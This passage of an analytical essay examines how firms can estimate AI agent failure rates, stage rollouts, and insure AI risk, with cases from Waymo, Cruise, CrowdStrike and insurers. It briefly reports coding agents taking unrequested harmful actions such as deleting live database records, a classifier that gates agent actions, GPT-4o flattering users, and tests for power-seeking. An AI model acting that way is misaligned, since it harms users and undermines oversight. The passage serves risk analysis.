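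The firms must also report their failures, and they may be reluctant to if they fear lawsuits or embarrassment. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to set up an anonymous, voluntary database for other incidents, modelled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. Voluntary reports can reveal a type of failure, but they are a poor way to estimate how often it happens because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. In medicine, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators advise against using such reports to estimate the frequency of side effects. To calculate a failure rate, the firms would also have to count the invoices that were handled correctly.

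### Near misses and stress tests

A single firm can learn more from mistakes it catches in time. Suppose clerks or bank controls stop 100 similar payments for every $50 million failure. The agent that fails once in 50,000 invoices would then produce a near miss about once in 500, so the manufacturer should see about 20 in its first 10,000 invoices.

Estimating the rate of disasters from near misses depends on knowing how many near misses there are for each disaster. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death, according to Kalra and Paddock's figures, but a self-driving car might have fewer minor crashes without being any less likely to kill someone. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on a decline in how often human drivers have to take over. An AI agent that stops making small, visible errors may look much safer even if its large errors are as common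 as before.

It can also be hard to tell whether something was a near miss. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a self-driving car brakes and no crash follows, that does not prove it needed to brake. Investigators have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked. The same problem arises when a clerk stops a suspicious payment, though a phone call to the supplier will often settle it.

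Stress testing means deliberately giving the agent difficult cases, such as an invoice with a misplaced decimal point or two suppliers with almost the same name. If such cases make up one invoice in 1,000 and account for every serious failure, 7,500 stress tests without a serious failure provide as much evidence of reliability as 7.5 million invoices from normal operation without one. A firm could run 7,500 tests in simulation and pay people to check them all.

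Stress tests reduce the amount of testing needed only if testers know where the failures are. An engineer can test a bridge by overloading it because weight is a known source of stress. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually has no such obvious source of stress and fails because of unexpected combinations of events. Stress tests are a good way to find faults, but a clean result is weak evidence about cases the testers did not think of.

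### Forecasting failures from small warning signs

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that have not yet appeared in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same request, so they estimate the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. A request that looks safe after one try may still produce that behaviour one time in 1,000.

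They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and calculate a score for each, −log(−log q), where q is the request's probability. Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers can extend that line to estimate how dangerous the worst request would be in a set many times larger.

They tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as power-seeking. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests.

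The manufacturer could do something similar by running 1,000 sample invoices through its agent several hundred times each. But a tenfold error in the estimated failure rate could reverse its decision. If it estimated a rate of one in five million and the true rate was one in 500,000, it would expect to lose an average of $10 per invoice but would lose $100.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of requests they started with. They think the method would work at larger scales, but checking this would be extremely expensive. They also assume that future requests will be the same kind as those in the test. Repeating the forecast while the model is in use would help if requests change gradually, but users may still give the model a new type of work without warning.

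The method also works only if the agent is slightly inconsistent. If an agent misreads a difficult invoice once in 1,000 attempts, repeated tests can reveal the weakness before it causes a loss. If it always misreads one rare layout and reads every other layout correctly, tests won't reveal the problem unless the sample includes that layout. So if agents became as consistent as Rabanser and colleagues want, some of the agents' remaining failures would be harder to predict.

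## What staged rollout catches and what it misses

A firm that cannot prove in advance that its agent is reliable can expand the agent's work in stages to limit the damage while it finds out. The optimistic argument holds only if these stages expose serious faults before many people depend on the system.

### How a rollout moves forward or stops

A firm can expand a rollout by adding users, tasks or permissions, or by raising the stakes of each task. Moving the agent from 1% to 10% of the same kind of invoices gives it more of the work it has already done, but raising its payment cap from $500 to $50,000, or letting it open new accounts, gives it work on which it has no track record. If the firm makes both kinds of change at once and errors rise, it will struggle to tell which one caused them.

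Before each stage, the firm should decide what to measure and which results would stop the rollout. The maker of the purchasing tool might pause if the agent made more mistakes than the clerks did on similar invoices, and withdraw the agent after any misdirected payment above $10,000. Setting the rule early helps because a manager who has promised savings will be tempted to explain away a bad result. Withdrawing the agent restores the old procedure but does not recover money already paid out.

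### What each stage would expose

Suppose the tool's maker has 120 customers like the manufacturer, which together pay 1 million invoices a month. A new version of the agent fails once in 50,000 invoices, and each failure costs $50 million. The maker gives the new version 1% of the invoices for a month, then 10% for a month, then all of them.

The 1% stage covers 10,000 invoices, so the maker should expect 0.2 failures on average and has an 82% chance of seeing none. The 10% stage should produce two failures on average, with about an 86% chance of at least one. Full release would produce about 20 failures a month, costing $1 billion.

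The chance of seeing at least one failure depends heavily on how common the fault is:

| One-month stage | Fails once in 1,000 | Fails once in 50,000 | Fails once in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of invoices | over 99% | 18% | 1% |
| 10% of invoices | over 99% | 86% | 10% |
| All invoices | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

Staged rollout is very good at finding common faults. But an agent that fails once in a million invoices would pass both trial stages about 90% of the time, even though its failures cost $50 per invoice on average and it saves only $20.

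Staged rollout saves money by reducing the number of failures that happen after the first one and before anyone reacts. At full release, the first failure would come after a day and a half on average, and at the 10% stage after about two weeks. If people took a week to notice it, the total loss would be about $283 million at full release, compared with $73 million at the 10% stage. If the maker noticed it immediately and withdrew the agent, the total loss would be $50 million in either case.

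A month-long stage is unlikely to catch errors that take longer than a month to appear. If customers check their accounts every quarter, the maker may have released the agent to everyone before the first complaint. Some errors, such as ordering a slightly weak part, may never come to light.

The 86% figure also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose they all come from one customer's unusual invoice layout. If the maker runs the 10% stage with 12 of its 120 customers, it has only a 10% chance of including that customer. If it instead runs the stage on 10% of every customer's invoices, the chance of seeing a failure returns to 86%. Customers who volunteer for a trial may also have tidier records than the rest, and their staff may watch a new agent more closely than they will a year later.

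Finally, staged rollout works only if somebody can survive the losses from failures. At the 10% stage, customers save $2 million but should expect to lose $100 million. A single failure would bankrupt a bookkeeping firm with $5 million in assets, so the firm could not learn the agent's failure rate and stay in business.

### Waymo's expansion

Self-driving cars are the best-documented example of staged rollout. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, spent years testing with a person behind the wheel before it opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It later added other cities, and began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. The company now operates in 15 American cities and uses closed-course trials and phased road tests when it expands, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

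Regulators add their own stages to a rollout. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger operating area, including San Diego and Sacramento, in November 2025. The state's utilities commission, which sets the conditions for carrying paying passengers, did not approve Waymo's passenger safety filing until August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or roughly 183 instead of 1,024.

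Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can repeat the calculation because it uses crash reports that the company must file with the federal government. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published its own estimate in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, which counted 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. The national figure for human drivers is about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, though it covers many roads that Waymo does not use.

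Insurance claims are more relevant to the optimistic argument because they reflect what a company might have to pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

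Nobody can yet tell from this record whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo has almost reached the 275 million miles that, by their calculation, a fleet with no deaths would need to pass their statistical test. But in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Even if that were the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to pass the same test. The company accepts that it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths.

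The crash comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. It combines results from many versions of the software, so a dangerous new version would barely change the total at first.

### What Waymo's recalls add

American companies must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and a recall may involve only a software update. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an incident close to the ideal case for staged rollout, because one obvious failure that hurt nobody was enough to prompt a response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo restricted driving where such floods were likely.

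Waymo was much slower to deal with collisions with chains and gates. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 of them between December 2022 and December 2024. None caused an injury, and Waymo was already working on improvements when NHTSA began to investigate. These collisions show that a visible failure does not automatically stop a rollout, although a company can reasonably keep operating while it repairs a minor fault.

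The early stages of Waymo's rollout missed a fault involving school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Combined with an older feature that discouraged the cars from blocking buses, this change made some cars that had stopped for a school bus drive on while its lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known failure came on 22 September. By mid-November, Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations but no collisions.

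Waymo installed the correction in stages that November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine a year later whether the correction had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed it. A correction is a new version of the software, so the firm has to collect evidence for it again.

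Waymo's freeway driving shows what can happen when a firm moves to higher stakes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records six incidents in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven of its cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

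The problem then recurred, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department as saying the incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, and in late November it still had no permanent solution for its 4,488 vehicles.

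None of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury, and freeway driving has stopped. Waymo imposed the restrictions in April and May, but in November the regulator acted first, after a correction that had seemed good enough to resume service. The incidents came in groups, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they reach the same cones, so a trial with many cars but few construction zones provides less evidence than its mileage suggests.

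### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours in August 2023. Less than eight weeks later, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

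A small trial would probably not have included this combination of events. The aftermath exposed a different weakness, in what Cruise told regulators. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a report that left out the dragging, and California's DMV accused it of withholding information. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the California State Assembly has since listed both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit as lost. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

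The company did suffer consequences for its failure, as it should under the optimistic argument. But a regulator can stop the next stage only if it learns what went wrong in the last one, and the company that wants to expand usually holds the recordings of what happened.

Tesla's robotaxi service, which is separate from the driver-assistance system in the Florida lawsuit, also began in stages. In June 2025, Tesla offered rides to invited customers in part of Austin, in a small number of cars with an employee in the front passenger seat. It enlarged the area and, in January 2026, began some rides without an employee in the car. These steps resemble Waymo's, but Tesla withheld crash descriptions from the public versions of its 2025 reports to NHTSA, so outsiders found it hard to judge whether the early results justified the later steps.

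### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is an example of widening permissions. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier, instead of the user, decides whether the agent may take each risky action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples of actions the classifier should block, such as deleting shared files after a vague request to tidy up. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

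At first, users had to opt in to auto mode. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans, while large companies still had to opt in. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users were approving 97% of requests, which suggested that many no longer read them. A quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission checks turned off. Anthropic also wanted the agent to work longer without interruption. In the company's tests, which included outside attempts to defeat the system and a study of paid testers, auto mode did at least as well as human approval.

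Anthropic compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Under manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. Under auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

These figures are encouraging, but they are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions per 10,000 would be harmful, so auto mode would be slightly worse overall. Users also chose their mode, and may have kept manual approval for more dangerous work. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer and give the agent more chances to do harm, which makes the lower figure more impressive.

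Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company built a better check for routine work, where people had stopped paying attention, but does not treat evidence from that work as enough for the most dangerous changes. But a default setting cannot enforce this distinction. A user who has watched auto mode handle 500 harmless changes may leave it on for a change that could take down a payment system.

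### CrowdStrike and the cost of skipping the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of its customers' operating systems. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to all its Windows customers at once, and about 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

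The CrowdStrike update was ordinary software, not AI delegation, but customers had let the company change their computers without asking them to approve each change. The fault was the kind that staging catches most easily, because it crashed almost every machine that loaded the update. Delta Air Lines, which sued CrowdStrike, says a test on one computer would have exposed the fault, and the judge cited that claim in a ruling quoted by Gizmodo.

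CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The July update was a data file describing new threats, and such files bypassed those stages. It made the program look for a 21st piece of information when the program had supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type had worked for several months because they accepted anything in the 21st position, so they had never tested the faulty part.

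A trial of even an hour on a few thousand machines would have prevented most of the damage, although there was a good reason to hurry. When attackers find a new method, the customers who receive the defence last remain exposed for longest.

Parametrix, a company that models losses for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and claims to have lost $550 million in revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its old computer systems and its refusal of help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

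Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent. The judge also let a computer trespass claim continue but dismissed others, including product liability. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* adds that the contract may cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyers put the cap in the single-digit millions of dollars, less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

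CrowdStrike therefore had little reason to fear damages from any one customer, though it had a lot of business to lose. After the outage, it promised to send these files to a small group of machines first, watch the results, widen the release gradually, and give customers more control over when they received them. These precautions were already familiar, but CrowdStrike had not applied them to this type of file. The episode is evidence that firms pull back after an expensive failure, but not that they pull back before losing much money.

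### Why a safe pilot reveals little about high stakes

A careful firm limits what can go wrong in a pilot, which also limits what the firm can learn from it. An agent with a $2,000 payment cap cannot empty an account or mishandle a whole payment run, so even 100,000 invoices handled without error provide almost no evidence about the risk of a $50 million failure.

The maker could raise the cap in steps, but the highest-stakes cases are usually the rarest. If each customer makes one large payment run a month, the manufacturer alone would have 12 results after a year. By the calculation behind the rule of three, 12 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about one in five. All 120 customers together would have 1,440 runs, which, if all were clean, would rule out rates above about one in 480, still far above the break-even rate of one in 2.5 million.

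A firm can partly address this by letting the agent prepare the large payments while clerks continue to make them, and then comparing the results. This provides evidence about difficult cases without the danger, much as Waymo's early cars drove with a person ready to take over. But the firm saves nothing while it pays for both. It also does not learn how the agent would behave after its own mistake, for example whether it would keep trying other accounts after the bank rejected a payment.

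Another option is to make high-stakes actions reversible. If the bank held every payment above $10,000 for 24 hours, the agent could work on real payment runs while clerks had time to cancel a bad one. The firm would collect relevant evidence while reducing the possible loss. This works for payments, but not for a car entering a construction zone at 65 mph, because there is no time to review its actions before they take effect.

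### When competitors shorten the stages

Long stages are expensive even when nothing goes wrong. While the agent handles 10% of the invoices, customers lose $20 in savings on each of the other 900,000, or $18 million a month. If the maker cuts that stage from a month to a week, its chance of seeing the fault that occurs once in 50,000 invoices falls from 86% to 37%.

Whether the longer stage is worthwhile depends on how likely a fault is. Suppose the new version has a 20% chance of having this fault, people take a week to notice a failure, and the maker must pay for all the losses and also loses the $18 million. A month at 10% would then reduce the expected loss by about $36 million compared with releasing the agent to everyone immediately, so the maker should wait.

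If a rival has already released its own agent and would take business worth $25 million during that month, waiting would cost the maker $43 million. The maker would therefore skip the stage, even though it pays for every failure. The delay would still be worthwhile for society as a whole, because the rival would gain the business the maker lost.

A regulator can prevent this by requiring every company to go through the same stages. California issues separate permits for testing cars with a driver, testing them without one, and carrying the public. According to the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permission to test with a driver, and six have received permission to test without one. No comparable system applies to payment agents, so the tool's maker can go from a demonstration to full release as quickly as its customers will accept.

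## Whether insurers can price AI risk and make their clients safer

An insurer could make staged release a condition of cover, which no regulator requires for payment agents. It could also charge more for an agent with weak safeguards. These terms can keep delegation in step with reliability only if insurers know roughly how risky each agent is and are willing to sell the policy.

### What goes into a premium

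A premium starts with the expected loss. Suppose a firm delegates 10,000 invoices a year and wants to insure the full $50 million loss from a failure. If its agent fails once in 2.5 million invoices, the expected loss is $200,000 a year, which equals the firm's gain from delegating. If the agent fails once in 50,000, the expected loss is $10 million a year. Even the worse agent has an 82% chance of a year without a failure, so the insurer can't tell from one clean year which premium is fair.

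Insurers therefore add a charge for uncertainty to the premium. Suppose the agent actually fails once in five million invoices, which makes the expected loss $100,000. The insurer thinks this rate is probably right but sees a 1% chance that the agent fails once in 50,000, so it calculates an expected loss of $199,000. Charging the firm the extra $99,000 would take nearly all of its gain from using the agent, before the insurer adds anything for expenses or profit. The firm would go back to its clerks even though the agent was worth using.

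The insurer also needs capital, the money it draws on when claims exceed premiums. Suppose it covers 1,000 such firms and is certain how reliable their agents are. It expects two failures a year. If failures are independent, more than six would occur only about once in 220 years, so $300 million, enough to cover six, is fairly safe. If investors want a 10% annual return on that money, this adds $30,000 per firm. The premium is then about $130,000, and the firm still gains by delegating.

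Suppose that about once a century, a fault in a shared model hits 100 of the firms at once. The average loss is only $50,000 per firm per year, but the insurer would need about $5 billion to pay the claims. At 10%, that capital costs $500,000 per firm. The premium rises to about $650,000, more than three times what the firm gains.

Trout and colleagues propose a formula with the same ingredients:

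premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Exposure is the amount of work the agent does. The system and sector factors adjust the price for the agent's design and the business it works in. In the example, the first three terms come to $100,000. If good safeguards multiply this by 0.8, a risky sector by 1.25 and accumulation by 1.3, a 10% profit margin brings the premium to about $144,000. The formula is only schematic, and it handles accumulation awkwardly. If the agent's own failure rate halves, the accumulation charge halves too, although the insurer still needs $5 billion in case the shared model fails.

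### Which tests of insurability AI fails

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern the losses: whether they occur at random, how large the worst could be, how large the average is, how often they happen, and how much more the client knows than the insurer. The other four are whether premiums are adequate and affordable, whether coverage limits are acceptable, whether the coverage is consistent with public policy, and whether it is legal.

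The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI. Jia, Eling and Wang's (2025) summary of the study, *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, names maximum loss, average loss and unequal information as the problems that stand out. CSIS lists the same three as outright failures in one place, but in another it mistakenly replaces average loss with loss frequency. In the full report, the association expects losses to become frequent enough to study in the medium term, and it describes its scoring as subjective.

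The CSIS assessment covers everything from copyright to medical advice, so a single type of agent could be easier to price. To show that AI has no stable average loss, CSIS cites cases ranging from 812 Canadian dollars in the Air Canada chatbot case to $1.5 billion in Anthropic's copyright settlement, including the $25 million that criminals using a deepfake took from the engineering firm Arup. Neither the settlement nor the fraud resulted from an agent's honest mistake in delegated work. An insurer that covered only agents' invoice payments below $10,000 would face a much narrower range of losses.

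Unequal information between insurers and clients is harder to overcome. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, the organisers warned that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers collect little information about how clients use AI. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, whereas only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and Lloyd's insurers may attract better-run clients, but the gap gives little reason to think insurers know more than the firms they cover.

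### The market in late 2026

Most AI losses still fall under silent coverage, in which older policies neither name nor exclude them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Insurers have not charged for this risk, and many probably do not know how much of it they hold. Silent coverage also hides evidence of faulty agents, because an insurer cannot see that the same agent is causing losses for several clients unless it records which claims involve AI.

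Insurers have begun to exclude this exposure from their policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made three generative-AI exclusions available in January 2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI, and state regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its coverage just because the claimant's lawyer mentions AI in the complaint. ISO confirmed in July that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

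Approval lets an insurer exclude AI but does not require it to. AIG obtained approval and says it has no current plans to use it. Reuters reported in August 2026 that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying their cover for AI instead of excluding it. This is consistent with the exclusion filings, many of which concern general liability policies rather than cyber policies. The clarifications matter because, as CSIS explains, a cyber policy that defines a "user" as an employee or contractor may not cover what a rogue agent does.

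CSIS also illustrates the retreat with a table of 14 AI risks and eight types of policy, in which about 80% of the combinations are excluded. The table is weak evidence, because the Geneva Association adapted it from work that the insurance broker Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. Many of the gaps also reflect the ordinary division of risks between policies. For example, employment insurance isn't meant to cover product recalls.

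Some insurers sell affirmative coverage, which names AI losses and prices them. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) up to $50 million. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven products in June 2026. AXA XL's extension to its cyber policies applies only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, so it would not help a manufacturer that rents an agent. In May, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued that fears about insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop. The new products support their argument, though only AIUC's limit is currently high enough to cover the $50 million failure.

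### What exclusions do to delegation

Silent coverage can encourage too much delegation, because a firm pays no extra premium for it. Suppose the manufacturer's old policy would pay $30 million of the $50 million failure. The manufacturer would then bear only $20 million, and its break-even failure rate would rise from one in 2.5 million to one in a million. If the insurer excludes AI at the next renewal, the manufacturer bears the whole loss again and should return some work to its clerks, so the exclusion strengthens premise 1.

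An exclusion does not make the bookkeeping firm with $5 million in assets more cautious. The old policy would pay only $30 million of a $50 million failure, so the firm would lose its $5 million with or without the policy. Its break-even rate stays at one in 250,000 and it keeps delegating, but its victims lose the $30 million that the insurer would have paid.

The evidence on which effect is more common is indirect. CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. Its main example is the 2012 sanctions, which kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their insurance. But nearly all major oil ports require proof of insurance, whereas a company can let an AI agent pay invoices without showing that it is insured. The argument is stronger where a lender or customer demands cover. After the attacks of September 2001,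 insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects halted because their bank loans required terrorism insurance.

Other evidence suggests that many firms would keep using AI uninsured, at least for a while. In early 2025 the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for businesses in six countries. More than 60% of those at medium and large firms believed their policies already covered generative AI. Some were probably right, but a firm that has not noticed an exclusion will not use AI less because of it.

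More than 90% of respondents wanted such cover, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% may not be enough, since for a firm that spends $500,000 a year on insurance it comes to $50,000, well short of the $130,000 premium in the example. Fewer than 40% of the smallest firms, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof, would pay even 10% more. Firms that had already suffered severe AI failures were more eager to buy, which is an early sign of adverse selection.

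A better test would track what firms do when their insurance cover changes. Regulators differ in what they have approved, and policies renew in different months, so some firms have lost their AI cover while similar firms still have it. Researchers could compare the two groups, much as Boomhower did with Texas oil producers.

### Where insurers may have reduced harm

The strongest evidence that insurers can make their clients safer comes from older industries. Trout and colleagues cite anaesthesia, where insurers faced rising malpractice costs in the 1970s. The insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began the Closed Claims Project, which pools settled claim files, studies what went wrong and recommends safer practices. Doctors who adopted the recommendations paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in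 100,000 in the 1990s.

Insurers were responsible for at most part of the tenfold fall in mortality. Blood-oxygen monitors became common in the 1980s, and drugs and training also improved. The discounts probably helped some of these changes spread, but the mortality figures don't show how much of the fall was due to the discounts.

Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% to 32% of claims. This drop alone does not show that such injuries became rarer, because claim files do not record the operations that went well. For example, if 56 of 100 claims were severe at first, and severe claims stayed at 56 while the others rose from 44 to 119, the severe share would fall to 32%.

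Nuclear power is a closer parallel to a rare and very expensive AI failure. In the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, while a government report estimated one every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that would be one every four years or one every 200 years. A later study found the insurers' estimate to be about right. Trout and colleagues credit the insurers' engineers and site inspections for its accuracy, though insurers also have a commercial reason to estimate high.

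After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, accredit their training and pool incident reports. The operators' mutual insurer backed the institute, and safer plants received discounts. Serious incidents declined sharply. But government regulation also became stricter, and operators had their own reasons to avoid another accident, so the decline doesn't prove that the insurer made plants safer. Nuclear insurers now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to reinsurers, which is more telling because they lose money if their confidence is misplaced.

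Both examples differ from the manufacturer's position. Anaesthetists do similar work on millions of patients, and an old claim remains informative for years. The American nuclear industry has about 100 reactors and few enough operators that they can watch each other. It is more like the handful of frontier developers for which Trout proposes a mutual than the thousands of firms that use their models. Trout also admits that people on both sides of the debate have mostly collected examples of insurers succeeding or failing, which cannot show how often insurers make clients safer.

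### Why cyber insurance disappointed

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance is the better guide to AI insurance. Insurers had poor data on attacks, relied on questionnaires, and often based premiums on a client's revenue instead of its security. According to CSIS's summary of Schwarcz and Wolff's account, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and set shallow security requirements that they enforced unevenly. Ransomware losses rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had been paying ransoms for their clients, which arguably made such attacks more profitable.

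A premium based on revenue would work badly for AI too. Suppose two firms have the same revenue and use the agent that fails once in five million invoices. One delegates 1,000 invoices a year, with an expected loss of $10,000, and the other delegates 100,000, with an expected loss of $1 million. If the insurer charges each the average, $505,000, the light user will decline, because it gains only $20,000 a year from the agent. The heavy user will accept, and the insurer will lose $495,000 a year on average.

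Trout and colleagues give a more favourable account of cyber insurance. They compare insurers by loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims. The best quarter of insurers averaged 29%, and the gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware surged. They take this as a sign that careful insurers choose safer clients and then make them safer.

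But the comparison groups insurers by the result it is meant to explain. Some insurers would have had few claims by luck, and luck matters more in a year of very large losses. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by raising its prices, without making anyone safer. The comparison would be more persuasive if the same insurers were in the best-performing quarter of insurers every year.

They also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. But insured businesses may have had better security to begin with, and insurers turn away some of the weakest applicants. The survey is still consistent with insurance having helped, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that insurance made most clients careless.

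Accidental errors by AI agents are easier to insure than cyberattacks in one respect. Criminals attack more often if insurers pay ransoms, but an agent does not misread more invoices just because its owner is insured. Insurers still face careless owners and poor information about risk. The information problem may be worse for AI because its loss data goes out of date so quickly.

### One fault, thousands of claims

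Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault in one model could therefore reach thousands of policyholders who have nothing else in common. In 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and withdrew the update a week later because many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. Every business using that version received the change at about the same time, so an insurer would have gained little by spreading its policies across industries.

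*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* explains why adding clients does not solve this. Suppose each client's expected claim is Y in a normal year, but with probability q a failure that affects all clients raises it to Z. As the insurer adds clients, the variance of the average claim falls towards q(1 − q)(Z − Y)² and no further.

In the earlier example, Y is $100,000 and q is 1%. Z is $5 million because the shared fault costs a tenth of the clients $50 million each. If failures were independent, the average claim would typically vary by about $71,000 with 1,000 clients and only $7,000 with 100,000. The shared fault alone makes it vary by almost $490,000, however many clients join.

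Causes other than software can also produce losses at many firms at once. A single court ruling could make thousands of firms liable for something their insurers had assumed was lawful. Agents from different companies could react to each other's mistakes, much as trading programs reacting to each other have caused sudden crashes in share prices.

Correlation may be lower than the 80% figure implies, because each developer offers several models with different weaknesses and most companies that build AI products keep a rival developer's model in reserve. The reserve model helps when the main one stops working, but not when the main one keeps running and pays the wrong supplier, because nobody knows to switch.

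For now, insurers keep limits low and exclude losses caused by a fault in the developer's model. This could leave the manufacturer with very little cover, because the exclusion may rule out the most common kind of agent mistake, and the manufacturer might not find out until after a loss. If the agent misreads an invoice, the insurer may blame the model, while the manufacturer may blame the way the product maker set it up. Trout and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell which is right without detailed logs.

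Insurers and clients can also disagree about whether losses count as one event or several. Suppose one fault misdirects three payments of $20 million each, and the policy pays up to $50 million per event. The insurer owes $60 million if these are three events but only $50 million if they are one. After the attack on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on a question of this kind.

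### Pricing from tests and logs

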